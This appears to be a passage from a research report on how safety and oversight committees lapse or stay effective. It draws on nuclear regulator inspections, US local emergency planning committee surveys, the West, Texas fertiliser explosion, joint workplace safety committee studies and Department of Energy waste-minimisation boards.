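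None of the entries mentions a missing quorum. That may be partly because each entry is only a line or two long. It may also be because a committee short of members usually postpones its meeting, so an inspector would see a late meeting, or no problem at all if the committee met in time.

The low rate of findings, five in about 260 inspections, is a poor guide to how often committees fail, because many of the inspections covered security or other subjects and inspectors depend heavily on records. NRC inspectors recorded no violations during routine safety inspections at Austin in November 2020 and November 2021, although staff had already used the camera without revising the procedure. American inspectors may also learn of a missed meeting much later than British inspectors would. When NRC inspectors checked Austin's committee in April 2023, they read minutes going back to 2020, whereas ONR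 should receive each set of minutes within 14 days.

### What compliance leaves out

The NRC asks its inspectors to look beyond attendance. At the larger research reactors, they must find out each year whether the operator has dealt with its committee's recommendations. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that this check could become a formality. Before the 2021 accident at the National Institute of Standards and Technology's reactor in Maryland, inspectors recorded every year that the audit committee had done its work, but they missed the warnings in its reports.

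Inspectors also relied on documents where the agency's own guidance favoured watching the work. At four other large research reactors, they watched fuel being moved in only one of 20 reactor-years between 2018 and 2022. The Inspector General accepted that the guidance allowed them to check fuel movements from records, but thought it needed changing. The NRC said its staff had considered the findings in planning improvements to the inspection programme. One of the promised improvements was better guidance on keeping the inspection procedures up to date. According to a later update from the NRC Office of the Inspector General, this was only partly complete by December 2025, a year after its target date.

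Inspection also depends on the standards an operator sets for itself. NRC's *Safety Reviews, Design Changes, and Modifications at Permanently Shutdown Reactors* (2021) tells inspectors to check that the safety review committee has the staff and training its charter calls for, and that charter may be part of the quality assurance plan. A utility that had moved its committee rules into the plan and later reduced them would face an easier inspection, even if the inspector's instructions stayed the same.

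ONR warns that compliance with Condition 13 does not necessarily show that a committee is effective. In the pump example, the company could refer the proposal on time, hold a valid meeting, send the minutes within 14 days and accept all the advice, even if the members never asked whether the site had enough maintenance staff for the new pumps. ONR therefore wants committees to consider staffing, outsourcing and safety culture as well as individual proposals, and tells inspectors to look for these subjects in the minutes. It also expects the company to arrange a periodic review of the committee's work by people outside the committee, covering the quality of the papers, the chairing, members' preparation and the clarity of the advice. The company may invite a member of another company's committee to watch a meeting. These checks call for judgement, and an inspector will find it harder to prove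 that a discussion was shallow than that the minutes were late.

The first inspection of the Austin laboratory's committee after the fuel event shows that a clean result can settle little. NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Safety Inspection Report No. 05000602/2023201* (2023) concluded that the committee had met and provided its reviews as required, and that design changes had gone through the proper process. The documents the inspectors used included the laboratory's April 2010 administrative procedure for controlling its procedures, apparently the one that had acquired the shortened form. Two months after the inspection, Whaley reported that the replacement instructions were still in draft.

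## Money, staff and members: evidence from local emergency planning committees

In 1986, after a chemical release at Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, the US Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. The Act required each state to appoint a commission, and each commission to set up local emergency planning committees (LEPCs), usually one per county. The states established about 4,010 LEPCs, and Congress gave most of them no money. Unlike a British nuclear safety committee, they had no regulator reading their minutes and no engineers who needed their advice before proceeding.

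Every committee's main task was to write a plan for responding to chemical accidents in its district, submit it to the state commission by October 1988 and review it every year. The law also required each committee to include elected officials, police, firefighters, hospital staff, journalists, community groups and the companies that handled the chemicals. Because the committees had the same duty but different resources, they offer unusually broad evidence on how much money, staff and willing members matter.

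Local emergency planning committees are public committees outside the companies, so they provide limited evidence about committees inside one. They plan for what happens after an accident and do not review changes to a plant. Many of their members are volunteers with other jobs, whereas a company can pay its employees to attend. The evidence about attendance and budgets may apply to company committees, though less strongly, but it shows almost nothing about whether managers heed a committee that advises them.

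### A large task, then a small one

In January 1989, three months after the plans were due, Conn, Owens and Rich sent questionnaires to the chairs of all the local committees in ten states. They report in *Communicating with the Public About Hazardous Materials* (1990) that most of the 199 committees that replied planned to do less once the state had accepted their plan. They warned that the replies might lean towards better organised committees. If so, even the better organised committees mostly expected to do less.

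The chemical committees had one demanding task with a deadline, then an annual review that a few members could finish in an afternoon. They lacked a nuclear committee's steady flow of referrals, so their survival depended more on local enthusiasm.

### Counting the inactive committees

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid for a national survey in 1994. Adams, Burns and Handwerk (1994), in *Nationwide LEPC Survey*, obtained answers from 1,151 committees, 80 per cent of those they sampled, and checked them against ten requirements of the law:

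- a chair;
- an emergency coordinator;
- an information coordinator;
- members from at least 12 of 13 specified groups;
- formal meetings;
- public advertisement of those meetings;
- an emergency plan submitted to the state commission;
- at least nine of ten required elements in the plan;
- a review of the plan in the past year;
- a newspaper notice that the plan and the local chemical data were open to the public.

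A committee counted as inactive if it did not meet most of the ten requirements, or if its chair said it was defunct, had never been active or was only beginning to organise. By that measure, 21 per cent were inactive. Another 39 per cent met most of the requirements but had significant gaps, and the remaining 40 per cent met at least nine.

Chairs had a reason to exaggerate their committees' work, so the researchers compared the answers of 112 committees in three states with state records. Only one had wrongly claimed to have submitted a finished plan. They also telephoned 150 committees that had not returned the questionnaire and found them about as active as those that had.

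Five years later the same university surveyed every committee that EPA knew of. The *1999 Nationwide LEPC Survey* (Starik, Adams and colleagues, 2000) received replies from 2,106 of 4,145 committees and classed 40.9 per cent of those that replied as inactive, or not complying with the law. Some 467 of these inactive committees filled in the full questionnaire and met four or fewer of eight legal requirements. The other 395 declared themselves inactive on a one-page form, and 64.3 per cent of them, about 254 committees, had once been active.

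Those 254 are the clearest cases of lapse in any of the surveys. Most of the other committees that called themselves inactive had never been active, and the rest were just starting. The 467 are harder to classify, because nearly a third still held regular meetings and 28.7 per cent had submitted a finished plan. Some had probably lapsed and others had always done the minimum, but the published results do not distinguish between the two groups.

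The 1994 and 1999 surveys do not establish that inactivity doubled. The share of inactive committees was almost twice as high in 1999, but according to that year's report, its comparisons with 1994 are not statistically significant. The surveys also measured different things. The 1994 researchers sampled one committee for every 120,000 residents of a state. Without weighting of this kind, more than half of their fifty-state sample would have come from New Jersey, New Hampshire, Massachusetts and Texas, which had hundreds of small districts each. But the weighting also favoured populous districts, where committees tended to be healthier.

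Suppose a country has 20 city committees, 10 per cent of them inactive, and 80 rural committees, 50 per cent of them inactive. A survey of all 100 would show 42 per cent inactive, but a sample of the same committees drawn half from cities and half from rural areas would show 30 per cent. The 1994 method comes closer to measuring how many Americans had a working committee, while the 1999 method comes closer to measuring how many committees were working. The legal tests also differed, and only half the committees replied in 1999. Inactivity may have risen, but these two figures are not enough to show that it did.

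The definition changed again in later counts. EPA emailed its *2008 Nationwide Survey of LEPCs* (2008) to 2,357 committees and received 939 replies. Of the 909 that said how often they met, 8.8 per cent had not met in the past year. The share among all committees was almost certainly higher, because only those with a working email address could reply.

In October 2021 the agency asked the state commissions instead. According to EPA's *National Survey of State Emergency Response Commissions*, the commissions listed 2,554 local committees as active, 635 as inactive and 601 as unknown. Between about 17 and 33 per cent were therefore inactive, depending on how many of the unknown committees were working.

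| Survey | Committees covered | What counted as inactive | Share inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1,151 | Failed to meet most of ten legal requirements, or chair reported inactivity | 21% |
| 1999 | 2,106 | Met four or fewer of eight legal requirements, or chair reported inactivity | 40.9% |
| 2008 | 909 | No meeting in the past 12 months | 8.8% |
| 2021 | 3,790 | None of seven listed activities in the past year | 17%, plus 16% unknown |

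Under the 2021 test, a committee could count as active without having met, as long as it had done any one of seven things in the past year, such as holding an exercise or giving chemical information to someone who asked for it. Some of the fall in the number of active committees was due to states merging county committees into regional ones, rather than to committees lapsing. EPA's *Nationwide Survey of EPCRA Implementing Agencies* web page, last updated in April 2025, lists no later survey.

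The 2021 results list 601 local committees as "unknown" because the commissions that are supposed to supervise them could not say whether they were working. Another state sent no list because it lacked the resources to compile one. Of the 52 commissions that replied, 24 had the equivalent of one full-time employee or less, 23 reported annual budgets of $50,000 or less, and five had held no meetings since the pandemic began.

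### What the committees blamed

In 1994, 67 per cent of the inactive committees blamed community indifference. Inadequate money came next, at 38 per cent, and 34 per cent saw no real chemical threat nearby. Committees could give more than one reason, and many also mentioned their small population.

In the 1999 answers, 42.6 per cent of the self-declared inactive committees gave two or more reasons for their inactivity. A further 22 per cent cited only a lack of local interest and participation, 15.7 per cent only a lack of serious chemical risks, and 6.8 per cent only a lack of money. The rest gave some other reason. Money evidently mattered to more committees than the 6.8 per cent, but few chairs thought it was the only reason.

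The 2008 survey found a similar pattern. When EPA asked all the committees for their greatest obstacle, funding was the most common answer, at 37.3 per cent. But among committees that had not met for a year, only 8.9 per cent gave insufficient resources as the reason, a category that included time and a place to meet as well as money. Another 30.4 per cent said the members were not interested, and 22.8 per cent said other meetings covered the committee's work. Funding may matter more to active committees because they have more plans to spend it on.

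These are also explanations that chairs gave for their own committees' failures. "Community indifference" puts the cause outside the committee, and it comes close to describing inactivity rather than explaining it. Chairs who had never advertised a meeting may have been right that the public was indifferent, but the lack of publicity may have been part of the reason. Conn and colleagues had found that committees that tried to publicise their information received more requests for it.

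### Money, size and hazard

Funding has the strongest statistical link with whether committees meet. In 2008, 1.3 per cent of committees with direct funding (about four of 312) had not met in the past year, compared with 13 per cent of those without (about 72 of 555).

Part of this difference probably arises because being active helps committees get money. Some states share federal grants only among committees that meet certain training requirements, and one commission told EPA that its main means of enforcement was withholding fee income from committees without plans. A committee that has stopped meeting will not qualify and has nobody left to apply. The link between money and activity therefore does not prove that a grant would revive an inactive committee.

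Committees can also function without a budget. Only 42 per cent of the functioning committees had one in 1994, and 87 per cent of the committees without direct funding in 2008 still met. More than half of the 2008 committees received help in kind, nearly always including a free meeting room. Some of their other duties cost more than meeting, though. State commissions said that a lack of money kept them from helping local committees write and practise plans or inspect plants. Money may affect what a committee can do between meetings more than whether it meets.

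Adams and colleagues found that population was the best predictor of inactivity. Forty-seven per cent of the inactive committees served fewer than 20,000 people, even though the sample over-represented larger districts. If small districts were less active because they were poorer, funding should rise with population much as activity does. The later surveys allow a rough check.

| District population | Not complying with the law, 1999 | Receiving direct funding, 2008 |
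|---|---|---|
| Under 50,000 | 34% | 37% |
| 50,001 to 100,000 | 18% | 32% |
| 100,001 to 500,000 | 14% | 33% |
| 500,001 to 1 million | 0% | 50% |
| Over 1 million | 30% | 63% |

Districts of up to 100,000 people had half the non-compliance rate of the smallest districts, but a slightly smaller share of them had direct funding. Access to direct funding therefore does not seem to explain why the smallest districts did worse. This comparison is crude because the columns come from different years and different sets of committees, the 1999 figures appear to leave out committees that returned the one-page form, and the funding question was yes-or-no, so it did not measure the amount. The 30 per cent for the largest districts represents only about ten committees.

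A shortage of people is a more likely explanation. The typical functioning committee in 1994 had 20 members, of whom 12 came to a meeting. Filling 20 seats takes one adult in 150 in a county with 3,000 adults, and one in 15,000 in a county with 300,000. The small county also has fewer hospital managers, journalists and environmental groups to choose from, and the same few people may already run the fire service and the school board. Twenty-eight state commissions listed a lack of staff at local committees among their two greatest difficulties, and 27 listed a lack of funding.

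The evidence that hazard keeps committees active is weaker. Of the committees that reported no chemical accidents in the previous five years, 11.1 per cent had not met in the past year, compared with 3.8 per cent of those reporting the most accidents. Accidents may keep members interested, but committees that don't meet may also be less likely to hear about accidents. In the 1989 survey, the number of chemical facilities in a district was not statistically related to how hard the committee worked to inform the public, though this was only one of its duties.

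Small, rural districts may also have fewer plants, fewer accidents and fewer possible members, and the published surveys cannot separate these influences because they compare meetings with funding, accidents and type of area one at a time. To isolate the effect of money, researchers would have to compare funded and unfunded committees in districts of similar size with similar plants, ideally before and after the funding began. They would soon run short of committees to compare. In 2008, 46 of about 416 rural committees and just one of 23 urban committees had not met.

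A committee that stops meeting because its district has no dangerous chemicals may have made a sensible decision. But EPA could not tell whether the districts with inactive committees contained hazardous plants, because companies send their chemical inventories to the states, local committees and fire departments rather than to EPA.

### West, Texas

On 17 April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser business in the small town of West set off an explosion that killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. The McLennan County committee was still meeting four times a year, according to *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. County officials reviewed the emergency plan annually and had formally revised it in 2010.

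The plan left out the plant, although one of its annexes was supposed to list every regulated facility in the county. The company had reported 34,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia, a toxic gas that triggers planning duties at 500 pounds, and had sent the committee a report on the ammonia every year since at least 2000. It also held 80,000 to 120,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser that exploded, but reported this only for 2012. The company was not on the attendance roster of any committee meeting in more than 21 years.

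The committee mistakenly thought the law exempted both chemicals because the company sold fertiliser to farmers, and it said the state commission had agreed. The exemption covers certain inventory reports but not the duty to plan for extremely hazardous substances such as ammonia. In EPA's view, it also does not cover chemicals that a retailer blends into fertiliser, as this company did. The Board found that EPA had published little general guidance on the point.

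Two months before the explosion, the company burned pallets and brush without telling the nearby school. The principal called the emergency services and evacuated the pupils for half an hour, and the school district then asked for advance notice of any further burning. The Board thought the company could have shared its plans through the committee.

On the night of the fire, nobody ordered an immediate evacuation. The Board attributed this partly to the lack of a plan for a fire at the plant's warehouse, and judged that a prompt evacuation would probably have reduced the deaths and injuries. It also criticised the firefighters' training and the lack of an organised system of command, so the committee's omission was one of several failings.

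Listing the plant might not have been enough. Federal law required the committee to plan for the ammonia but not for the ammonium nitrate, which was not on the list of extremely hazardous substances. A plan written only for the ammonia would have prepared firefighters for a toxic gas cloud. To prepare them for an explosion, the committee would have had to go beyond its federal duty and ask what else was in the building.

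## Joint worker and management committees

A joint workplace committee includes both managers and the workers who face the hazards, whereas the fertiliser company at West did not attend the county committee's meetings. Managers and workers can put pressure on each other, which can keep the committee going even if no regulator reads its minutes.

Suppose workers in a factory tell their representatives on the safety committee that a press has lost its guard. The representatives raise it at the next meeting, and the managers promise a new one. If it doesn't arrive, the workers can complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, which may send an inspector and issue a citation, a formal notice of a violation. Managers generally want to avoid inspections and citations, so they have a reason to attend the committee and act on what they hear.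 Workers have a reason to attend as long as the committee gets guards replaced.

Either workers or managers can cause a committee to lapse. If workers lose interest, managers can cancel meetings without anyone objecting, and if managers never provide the guards workers ask for, workers will stop asking. Some laws let the committee seek outside help. In New Brunswick, Canada, it can take a disagreement with the employer to the regulator, according to WorkSafeNB's *Joint Health and Safety Committees*.

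### Pressure from the law and the union

Kochan, Dyer and Lipsky (1977), in *The effectiveness of union-management safety and health committees*, studied this relationship in unionised American plants. They used questionnaires and interviews with committee members from the International Association of Machinists and managers from the same plants. They judged a committee by how many recommendations it had made in the past six months and how many major safety changes the plant had made in the past year.

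Committees did better on these measures if they met often, if the union thought both sides cooperated, and if ordinary workers brought problems to their representatives and heard back at union meetings. They also did better where the union perceived pressure from OSHA. The link with frequent meetings is partly automatic, since a committee that meets weekly has more chances to make recommendations than one that meets quarterly. Because the study compared committees that already existed, it is better evidence of what made them productive than of what stopped them from lapsing. Most of the plants were probably in ordinary manufacturing.

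Levinson (1984), in a thesis on safety in a Scottish local authority, reports that Kochan and colleagues found managers' behaviour towards the union to be largely a response to pressure from the law and the union. Union representatives cooperated more when their members were involved and pressed them to cooperate. Managers accepted the committees because the committees could only advise. This also suited the union, which did not have to share the blame for unpopular decisions and could take a rejected proposal to the next contract negotiations.

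Unions tended to become active on safety only when they thought managers needed pushing, and did less when they believed legal pressure was already strong enough. Tougher inspection could therefore make managers more attentive to safety and unions less so, although in this study OSHA pressure was associated with better results overall.

Leopold and Beaumont (1983) interviewed 229 safety committee members at 51 British manufacturing plants for *Health, safety and industrial relations*. More than 90 per cent of the managers said the unions had never called in a factory inspector or had done so only very occasionally. Managers and worker representatives saw safety as a shared interest far more than they did wages, so they may have settled most problems themselves. But most worker representatives also said that their members took little interest in the committee unless a problem affected them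 personally. In such a plant, pressure from workers might depend on one or two determined representatives.

### Having a committee and having a good one

*The Impact of Health and Safety Committees* (Boden, Hall and colleagues, 1984) reports on a 1981 survey sent to 290 large manufacturing firms in Massachusetts, of which 127 replied. Of the 74 unionised firms that replied, 67 per cent had a joint committee. The study compared those with and without one, using OSHA records from 1973 to 1980 and adjusting for each industry's average. It found virtually no difference in the number of inspections that followed workers' complaints, or in the number of serious citations per hour of inspection.

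Having a committee was therefore a weak indicator of a firm's safety record, but this does not show that committees achieve nothing. Some were probably formed after the inspections used to judge them, and firms with poor committees may have been less likely to reply.

The researchers then conducted 41 interviews with worker and management members at 13 of the firms. Members rated their committees as more effective where they also thought management was committed to safety. Ratings showed no clear relationship with the committee's age or size, the length or frequency of its meetings, or whether the union contract required it. The study could hardly have detected an effect of frequency, though, because 11 of the 13 committees met every four or five weeks and the other two met weekly.

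The researchers also compared the interview answers with the OSHA records for 12 of the firms (11 for citations). In the table, −1 would mean that a feature always went with fewer complaints or citations, +1 that it always went with more, and 0 that there was no relationship.

| Feature of the committee | Complaint inspections | Serious citations per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Members thought it effective | −0.81 | −0.58 |
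| Management committed to safety | −0.71 | −0.43 |
| More powers for members | −0.78 | +0.42 |
| More subjects reviewed regularly | −0.88 | +0.64 |

Firms whose committee members considered their committee effective had fewer complaints and fewer serious citations. Firms whose committees had more powers and reviewed more subjects also had fewer complaints but, if anything, more serious citations. A busy committee may win workers' confidence without making the plant safer, or a dangerous plant may give its committee more to do. The differences in citations may also be due to chance, since none is statistically significant by the usual standard.

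Boden and colleagues suggested that the commitment of managers and workers might matter more than a committee's formal features. In *Labor-management cooperation in Illinois*, Mahan, Maclin and colleagues (2018) describe a case from a more hazardous industry, Afton Chemical's plant in Sauget. They credit significant safety improvements there to committed leaders on both sides who built trust and trained the whole workforce. A single success cannot show how often commitment is enough. Commitment is also hard to measure separately from success, because people who have just fixed a problem together are likely to describe each other as committed.

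### Practices and injury claims in Connecticut

Since 1995, Connecticut has required joint committees at employers with 25 or more employees and at smaller employers whose injury rates exceed the state average. The committees must meet at least quarterly, at least half their members must be hourly workers, and state staff regularly visit workplaces to check compliance. For *Characteristics of Effective Health and Safety Committees* (2013), Morse, Bracker and colleagues wrote to 505 manufacturing committees and received answers from 380 members at 176 sites.

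The average committee had 8.7 members, and the researchers estimated that it took up 1,167 hours of their time a year, worth about $40,500. Nearly all of this was work between meetings, estimated from ordinary members' reports that they spent 2.4 hours a week on it. Chairs thought those members spent only 1.4 hours, which would reduce the total to about 770 hours. Even the lower figure is a substantial cost for a small factory, so managers who see no benefit have a reason to let the committee lapse.

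The researchers compared the chairs' answers with injury claims from 2004 to 2009. Plants whose chairs rated the speed of correcting hazards highly had 2.7 reported injuries a year per 100 employees, compared with 3.6 at other plants. Plants whose committees spent more time planning safety training had 2.5, compared with 3.4. Plants whose chairs considered ergonomics, or fitting the work to the worker's body, highly important had 2.3, compared with 3.6. Plants whose committees met more often than once a quarter had no fewer injuries than the others.

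Other results show how easily an effect can be mistaken for a cause. Workplaces whose committees spent more time reviewing accident statistics had higher injury rates, presumably because there were more accidents to review. Likewise, a plant with few hazards may correct them quickly because there are few to correct.

Many of the study's findings could also be due to chance. Morse and colleagues made about 95 comparisons and marked those that chance alone would produce less than 10 per cent of the time. Even if none of the practices were connected with injuries, about nine or ten comparisons would be expected to pass that test, and 12 did. They called the study exploratory and asked for others that follow committees over time. Prompt repairs are still a sensible goal, but these figures are weak evidence that they reduce injuries.

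The clearest result was that injury rates were higher at plants where the committee's managers and hourly workers disagreed more about how safe the workplace was. The correlation across 49 plants was 0.52, and the pattern held whichever side was more optimistic. Nearly all of it came from nine unionised plants. One possible explanation is that managers and workers on these committees met without learning what the other side knew, but frequent injuries could also have caused the disagreement.

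### Start-up, middle age and dormancy

*Launching & Building Effective Joint Health & Safety Committees* (2002), a training manual from the UAW, the American car workers' union, describes three phases in a committee's life, each with different dangers. A federal health institute funded the course, and the union reviewed the manual in 2011 under an OSHA grant.

A new committee can fail before it has done anything useful. Its members may have too little training and no clear idea of their role. The company may give them no authority or paid time, and the amount of work may overwhelm them. Union members may defer to managers as the experts.

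In the intermediate phase, members need new projects to stay interested, and nobody may be checking whether the committee is achieving anything. The manual suggests counting how many planned inspections were done and how many of the committee's proposals managers approved and carried out on time. Members can also become so absorbed in regulations that they overlook hazards the rules do not cover, or behave like police and alienate the workers they represent.

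Once a committee has fixed the main hazards, trained the workforce and settled its procedures, its work becomes routine, and it may go dormant and miss new problems. The union suggests inviting workers and supervisors to meetings as guests, asking committees from other plants to walk round the site, and giving the workforce a yearly report on the committee's work. It also suggests considering fewer meetings, but warns that this could become "another nail in your Committee's coffin".

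The manual offers practical advice and no data, but Leopold and Beaumont heard of something similar in Britain. One interviewee said recent meetings had led to no changes and that "the most important things have now been done". The production director of a clothing factory, a low-risk workplace, called safety committees a nuisance.

Committees do not always become less effective with age. The 13 Massachusetts committees ranged in age from four months to 25 years, and members of the older ones did not rate them as less effective. But the sample could not include committees that had already lapsed, so it probably understates how much committees decline with age.

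### What happened when the law required committees

British governments and factory inspectors encouraged voluntary committees for decades with limited success. In 1969 only 27 per cent of the plants that inspectors surveyed had one. Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act in 1974, and from October 1978 regulations gave union safety representatives the right to demand a committee.

*A failure of voluntarism* (Beaumont and Leopold, 1982) shows the effect with a University of Warwick survey of 970 manufacturing plants. The survey took place in the winter before the regulations came into force, when employers already knew roughly what the rules would require.

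| Industry | Committee before the 1974 bill | Committee set up since | No committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipbuilding | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Metal manufacture | 59% | 28% | 11% |
| Chemicals | 51% | 38% | 12% |
| Clothing and footwear | 18% | 48% | 33% |
| All plants | 44% | 37% | 18% |

Hazardous industries had often formed committees without a law requiring them, although the shipbuilding figures cover only 11 yards. The prospect of legislation made the most difference in low-risk industries such as clothing, where workers and managers had seen less need for a committee. Committees in those industries might also have the least to do.

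The regulations depended on unions using them. In October 1979 the Health and Safety Executive found union-appointed safety representatives in only 17 per cent of 6,630 workplaces. Those workplaces were mostly the larger ones, so they employed 79 per cent of the workers.

A committee can exist without meeting regularly. In Connecticut, where the law required quarterly meetings, 8.3 per cent of chairs said their committees met less often. The true share was probably higher, since only about a third of the plants replied and chairs were reporting their own breaches. State records show that 57 per cent of non-union committees met only quarterly, compared with 29 per cent of those in unionised plants, where monthly meetings were more common. Union pressure may explain the difference, but so may plant size, since unionised plants tended to be larger.

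Ontario's experience was worse. *Joint Committees* (Egarian, 1990) reports that a government survey of 3,000 committees found very low compliance six years after the province's law took effect in 1979.

More recent evidence provides little information about lapses. The Canadian Labour Program's *Research summary* (2025) reports a survey of 233 committee members in federally regulated industries, 34 of whom also gave interviews. Most described their committees as very effective, and those who did were much more likely to report clear and consistent procedures. But like the emailed survey of American emergency planning committees, this survey probably missed most defunct committees. British Columbia requires a written evaluation of every joint committee each year, according to WorkSafeBC's *Joint health & safety committees and worker health & safety representatives*. An evaluation would reveal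 a lapse, but an employer that has let its committee lapse may also neglect the evaluation.

### Do committees replace union action?

In September 1991 a fire at the Imperial Food Products poultry plant in Hamlet, North Carolina, killed 25 workers, many of whom had found the exits locked or blocked. The plant had no safety committee and had never held a fire drill. About 100 miles away, a similar plant owned by Equity Meats had a committee of five workers and five managers that ran fire drills and regularly checked the exits. *Safe and Sound* (Watchman, 1994) compared the two plants to support a bill that would have required a committee at every American employer with 11 or more employees. Congress adjourned without passing the bill, but North Carolina began requiring committees at employers with poor safety records.

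Watchman, who wrote the article while working for a Senate labour subcommittee, gave a persuasive example, but it does not isolate the committee's effect. Equity Meats also had a union, whose contract required the committee, and the union might have got the exits unlocked without it.

Egarian, who worked for an American union, thought that joint committees could weaken unions by teaching union members to rely on the committees. Her main example was a New York union for 57,000 state employees, many of whom faced asbestos, infectious diseases or assaults. From 1985 the union built a network of more than 200 local committees, which met quarterly, and helped train more than 1,000 managers and committee members. Local managers passed expensive problems up to a state office that, according to a specialist who had worked for the union, disliked spending money. The state spent less than a third of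 the $900,000 that the latest agreement had set aside for safety. After five years the injury and illness rate had risen to 15.3 per cent.

These committees kept meeting without getting much done. It is less clear that they had made the union passive, since it was still filing about seven complaints a month with the state regulator. The training may also have led workers to report more injuries.

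Mechanics in Massachusetts used both a joint committee and direct action. The committee identified asbestos in brake linings as a hazard and organised training, but its management members said there was no money for equipment. The mechanics refused to work on brakes, and after four months managers installed enclosures in every garage. Egarian rightly treats this as a victory for independent action, but the committee had helped to establish that the brake linings were hazardous.

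The statistical evidence for mandates is mixed. Morse and colleagues cite a 2001 comparison of American states by Smitha and colleagues, in which mandatory committees had the largest effect on injury rates of any state-level factor. But states often pass several measures at once. Connecticut, for example, introduced its mandate as part of a broad reform of workers' compensation, which could itself have changed how many injuries workers reported.

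Pennsylvania instead offered employers a 5 per cent discount on their compensation insurance for having a committee. Liu and colleagues found in 2010 that participation in the program did not reduce injuries overall, but that firms that trained committee members and prepared agendas had lower injury rates. This fits the Massachusetts finding that how a committee works matters more than whether a firm has one.

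In Britain, the TUC's *The Union Effect* cites a 1995 study in which manufacturers with union safety committees had half the injury rate of those that managed safety without unions or joint arrangements. As the federation of British unions, the TUC has an interest in the result. Morse and colleagues cite what appears to be the same study, but they report that it found committees reduced injuries, with little difference between union and non-union ones.

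Egarian's objection is stronger where a government uses committees to replace inspectors. In Ontario, the inspectors' union said the province had sharply cut the number of inspectors after the 1979 law, and that the remaining inspectors sent unresolved problems back to the committees instead of ordering employers to act. The committees could only advise, so employers had little to fear from ignoring them. If unions also push less when they think the law is already putting pressure on employers, as Kochan and colleagues found, such a policy could reduce pressure from both inspectors and unions.

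A union can protect itself by keeping its own committee. The Teamsters' *Health and Safety Committees* advises every local branch to run one alongside any joint committee, and points out that most of a union committee's work needs no agreement with management. In Boden and colleagues' survey, 15 per cent of the unionised firms had a union-only committee.

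## Waste-minimisation committees

A waste-minimisation committee can measure its results in waste avoided and disposal money saved, whereas nobody can count the injuries that a joint workplace committee has prevented. In the 1996 fiscal year the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which made material for nuclear weapons, avoided creating about 175,000 cubic feet of waste (nearly 5,000 cubic metres), partly by copying methods from commercial industry. *Utilizing Commercial Best Practices*, a conference paper on the site's programme, puts the saving in disposal costs at about $17.7 million, or roughly $3,600 per cubic metre.

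Comparing disposal prices with project costs makes it easy to show when a waste-minimisation committee is worth having and when it no longer is. Suppose a site pays $3,600 per cubic metre to dispose of radioactive waste, and its committee has three ideas for reducing it. Sorting out uncontaminated paper would avoid 300 cubic metres a year at $300 per cubic metre, washable protective clothing would avoid 200 at $1,500, and rebuilding a process line would avoid 100 at $5,000. The committee recommends the sorting and the clothing, which together save about $1.4 million a year. It then has no more projects that would save money, although the site still produces plenty of waste. If the disposal price fell to $1,000, the clothing would no longer save money either, and the yearly saving would drop to $210,000. A nuclear safety committee still has work as long as engineers keep changing the plant.

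By 1992, some waste-reduction targets at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in California, were already very small. The laboratory's *Waste Minimization and Pollution Prevention Awareness Plan* (1992) identifies contaminated water as the largest category of hazardous waste, which staff had reduced but could not eliminate. Replacing hazardous solvents was still a large task, but the goals for the coming year also included recycling 5,000 pounds of contaminated rags a year and finding alternatives to disposable batteries. The laboratory accepted that assessing a very small source of waste might cost more than it saved.

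### Laws, orders and the price of disposal

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main federal law on hazardous waste, requires organisations that produce such waste to have a programme for reducing its volume or toxicity to the degree they judge "economically practicable". If disposal becomes cheaper, they must still have a programme, but the programme may involve less work. DOE's orders also covered radioactive waste, and required each site to write a plan, review it annually and report its progress.

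These rules, as summarised in Livermore's plan, required a programme, a plan and reports, but not a committee. An American site could drop its waste committee and still comply, whereas a British nuclear company that dropped its safety committee would break its licence.

Rising disposal costs gave sites a stronger reason to reduce waste. Savannah River used to treat everything from its radiation control areas as low-level radioactive waste, whether or not it was radioactive, because burying it all was cheapest. By 1999 that was no longer true, according to the Savannah River Site Citizens Advisory Board's *Pollution Prevention at SRS* (1999), which cited cost differences of up to a factor of 1,000 or more. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico was also short of space. *2004 Pollution Prevention Roadmap* (Carlson, Dorries and colleagues, 2004) described severe limits on the laboratory's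 capacity to bury low-level waste and to store waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous.

High costs change behaviour only if the people who create the waste pay them. Until 1998 DOE's environmental management office paid for all waste disposal, including waste from projects that other DOE offices funded. Balkey and Wieneke (2000), in *Waste Management, Environmental Compliance and Pollution Prevention*, explain that charging those projects' sponsors for new waste gave them an incentive to produce less. But several projects at Los Alamos could share one process, so staff first had to work out which project had produced which waste. Livermore had a similar difficulty. Its director, John Nuckolls, promised in 1989 that each programme would pay for its own waste, but in 1992 the laboratory still did not divide overhead costs between types of waste.

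Targets can keep a programme going after it stops saving money. Balkey and Wieneke report that Los Alamos began sorting its ordinary rubbish for recycling because its contract with the Department of Energy (DOE) set a reduction goal, even though the sorting did not pay for itself. DOE (1996) had told all its sites to consider pollution prevention when awarding contracts and deciding contractors' fees.

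### A board of twelve offices

On 13 May 1992 Secretary of Energy James Watkins created a Waste Minimization and Pollution Prevention Executive Board for the whole department. Its founding notice, the Department of Energy's *Waste Minimization Crosscut Plan Implementation* (1992), gave seats to the heads or principal deputies of 12 offices. The assistant secretary for environmental restoration and waste management chaired the board and had to convene it at least quarterly, and the board had to send Watkins a progress memorandum every quarter. An older Waste Reduction Steering Committee, under the director of the Waste Minimization Division, would report to the board and coordinate the work at headquarters.

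The board's members controlled budgets, and it had to meet a minimum number of times and had tasks with deadlines. Watkins wanted a policy statement by the end of July 1992, a complete plan by mid-February 1993 and the first annual report on the department's waste by the end of April 1993. DOE issued the policy three weeks late. It produced the annual report but did not publish its next plan until 28 February 1994, under a new secretary, Hazel O'Leary.

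The Department of Energy's *Waste Minimization/Pollution Prevention Crosscut Plan 1994* (1994) records only two board meetings. In May 1992 members approved the department's first plan, and in September they agreed to join a federal programme to reduce releases of 17 toxic chemicals. If the board had met every quarter, it would have held at least seven meetings by the time the 1994 plan came out. The two meetings appear in a list of accomplishments, so the plan may omit others that achieved less. Under the plan, the board was also supposed to report to the secretary "on a regular basis", a looser requirement than a memorandum every quarter.

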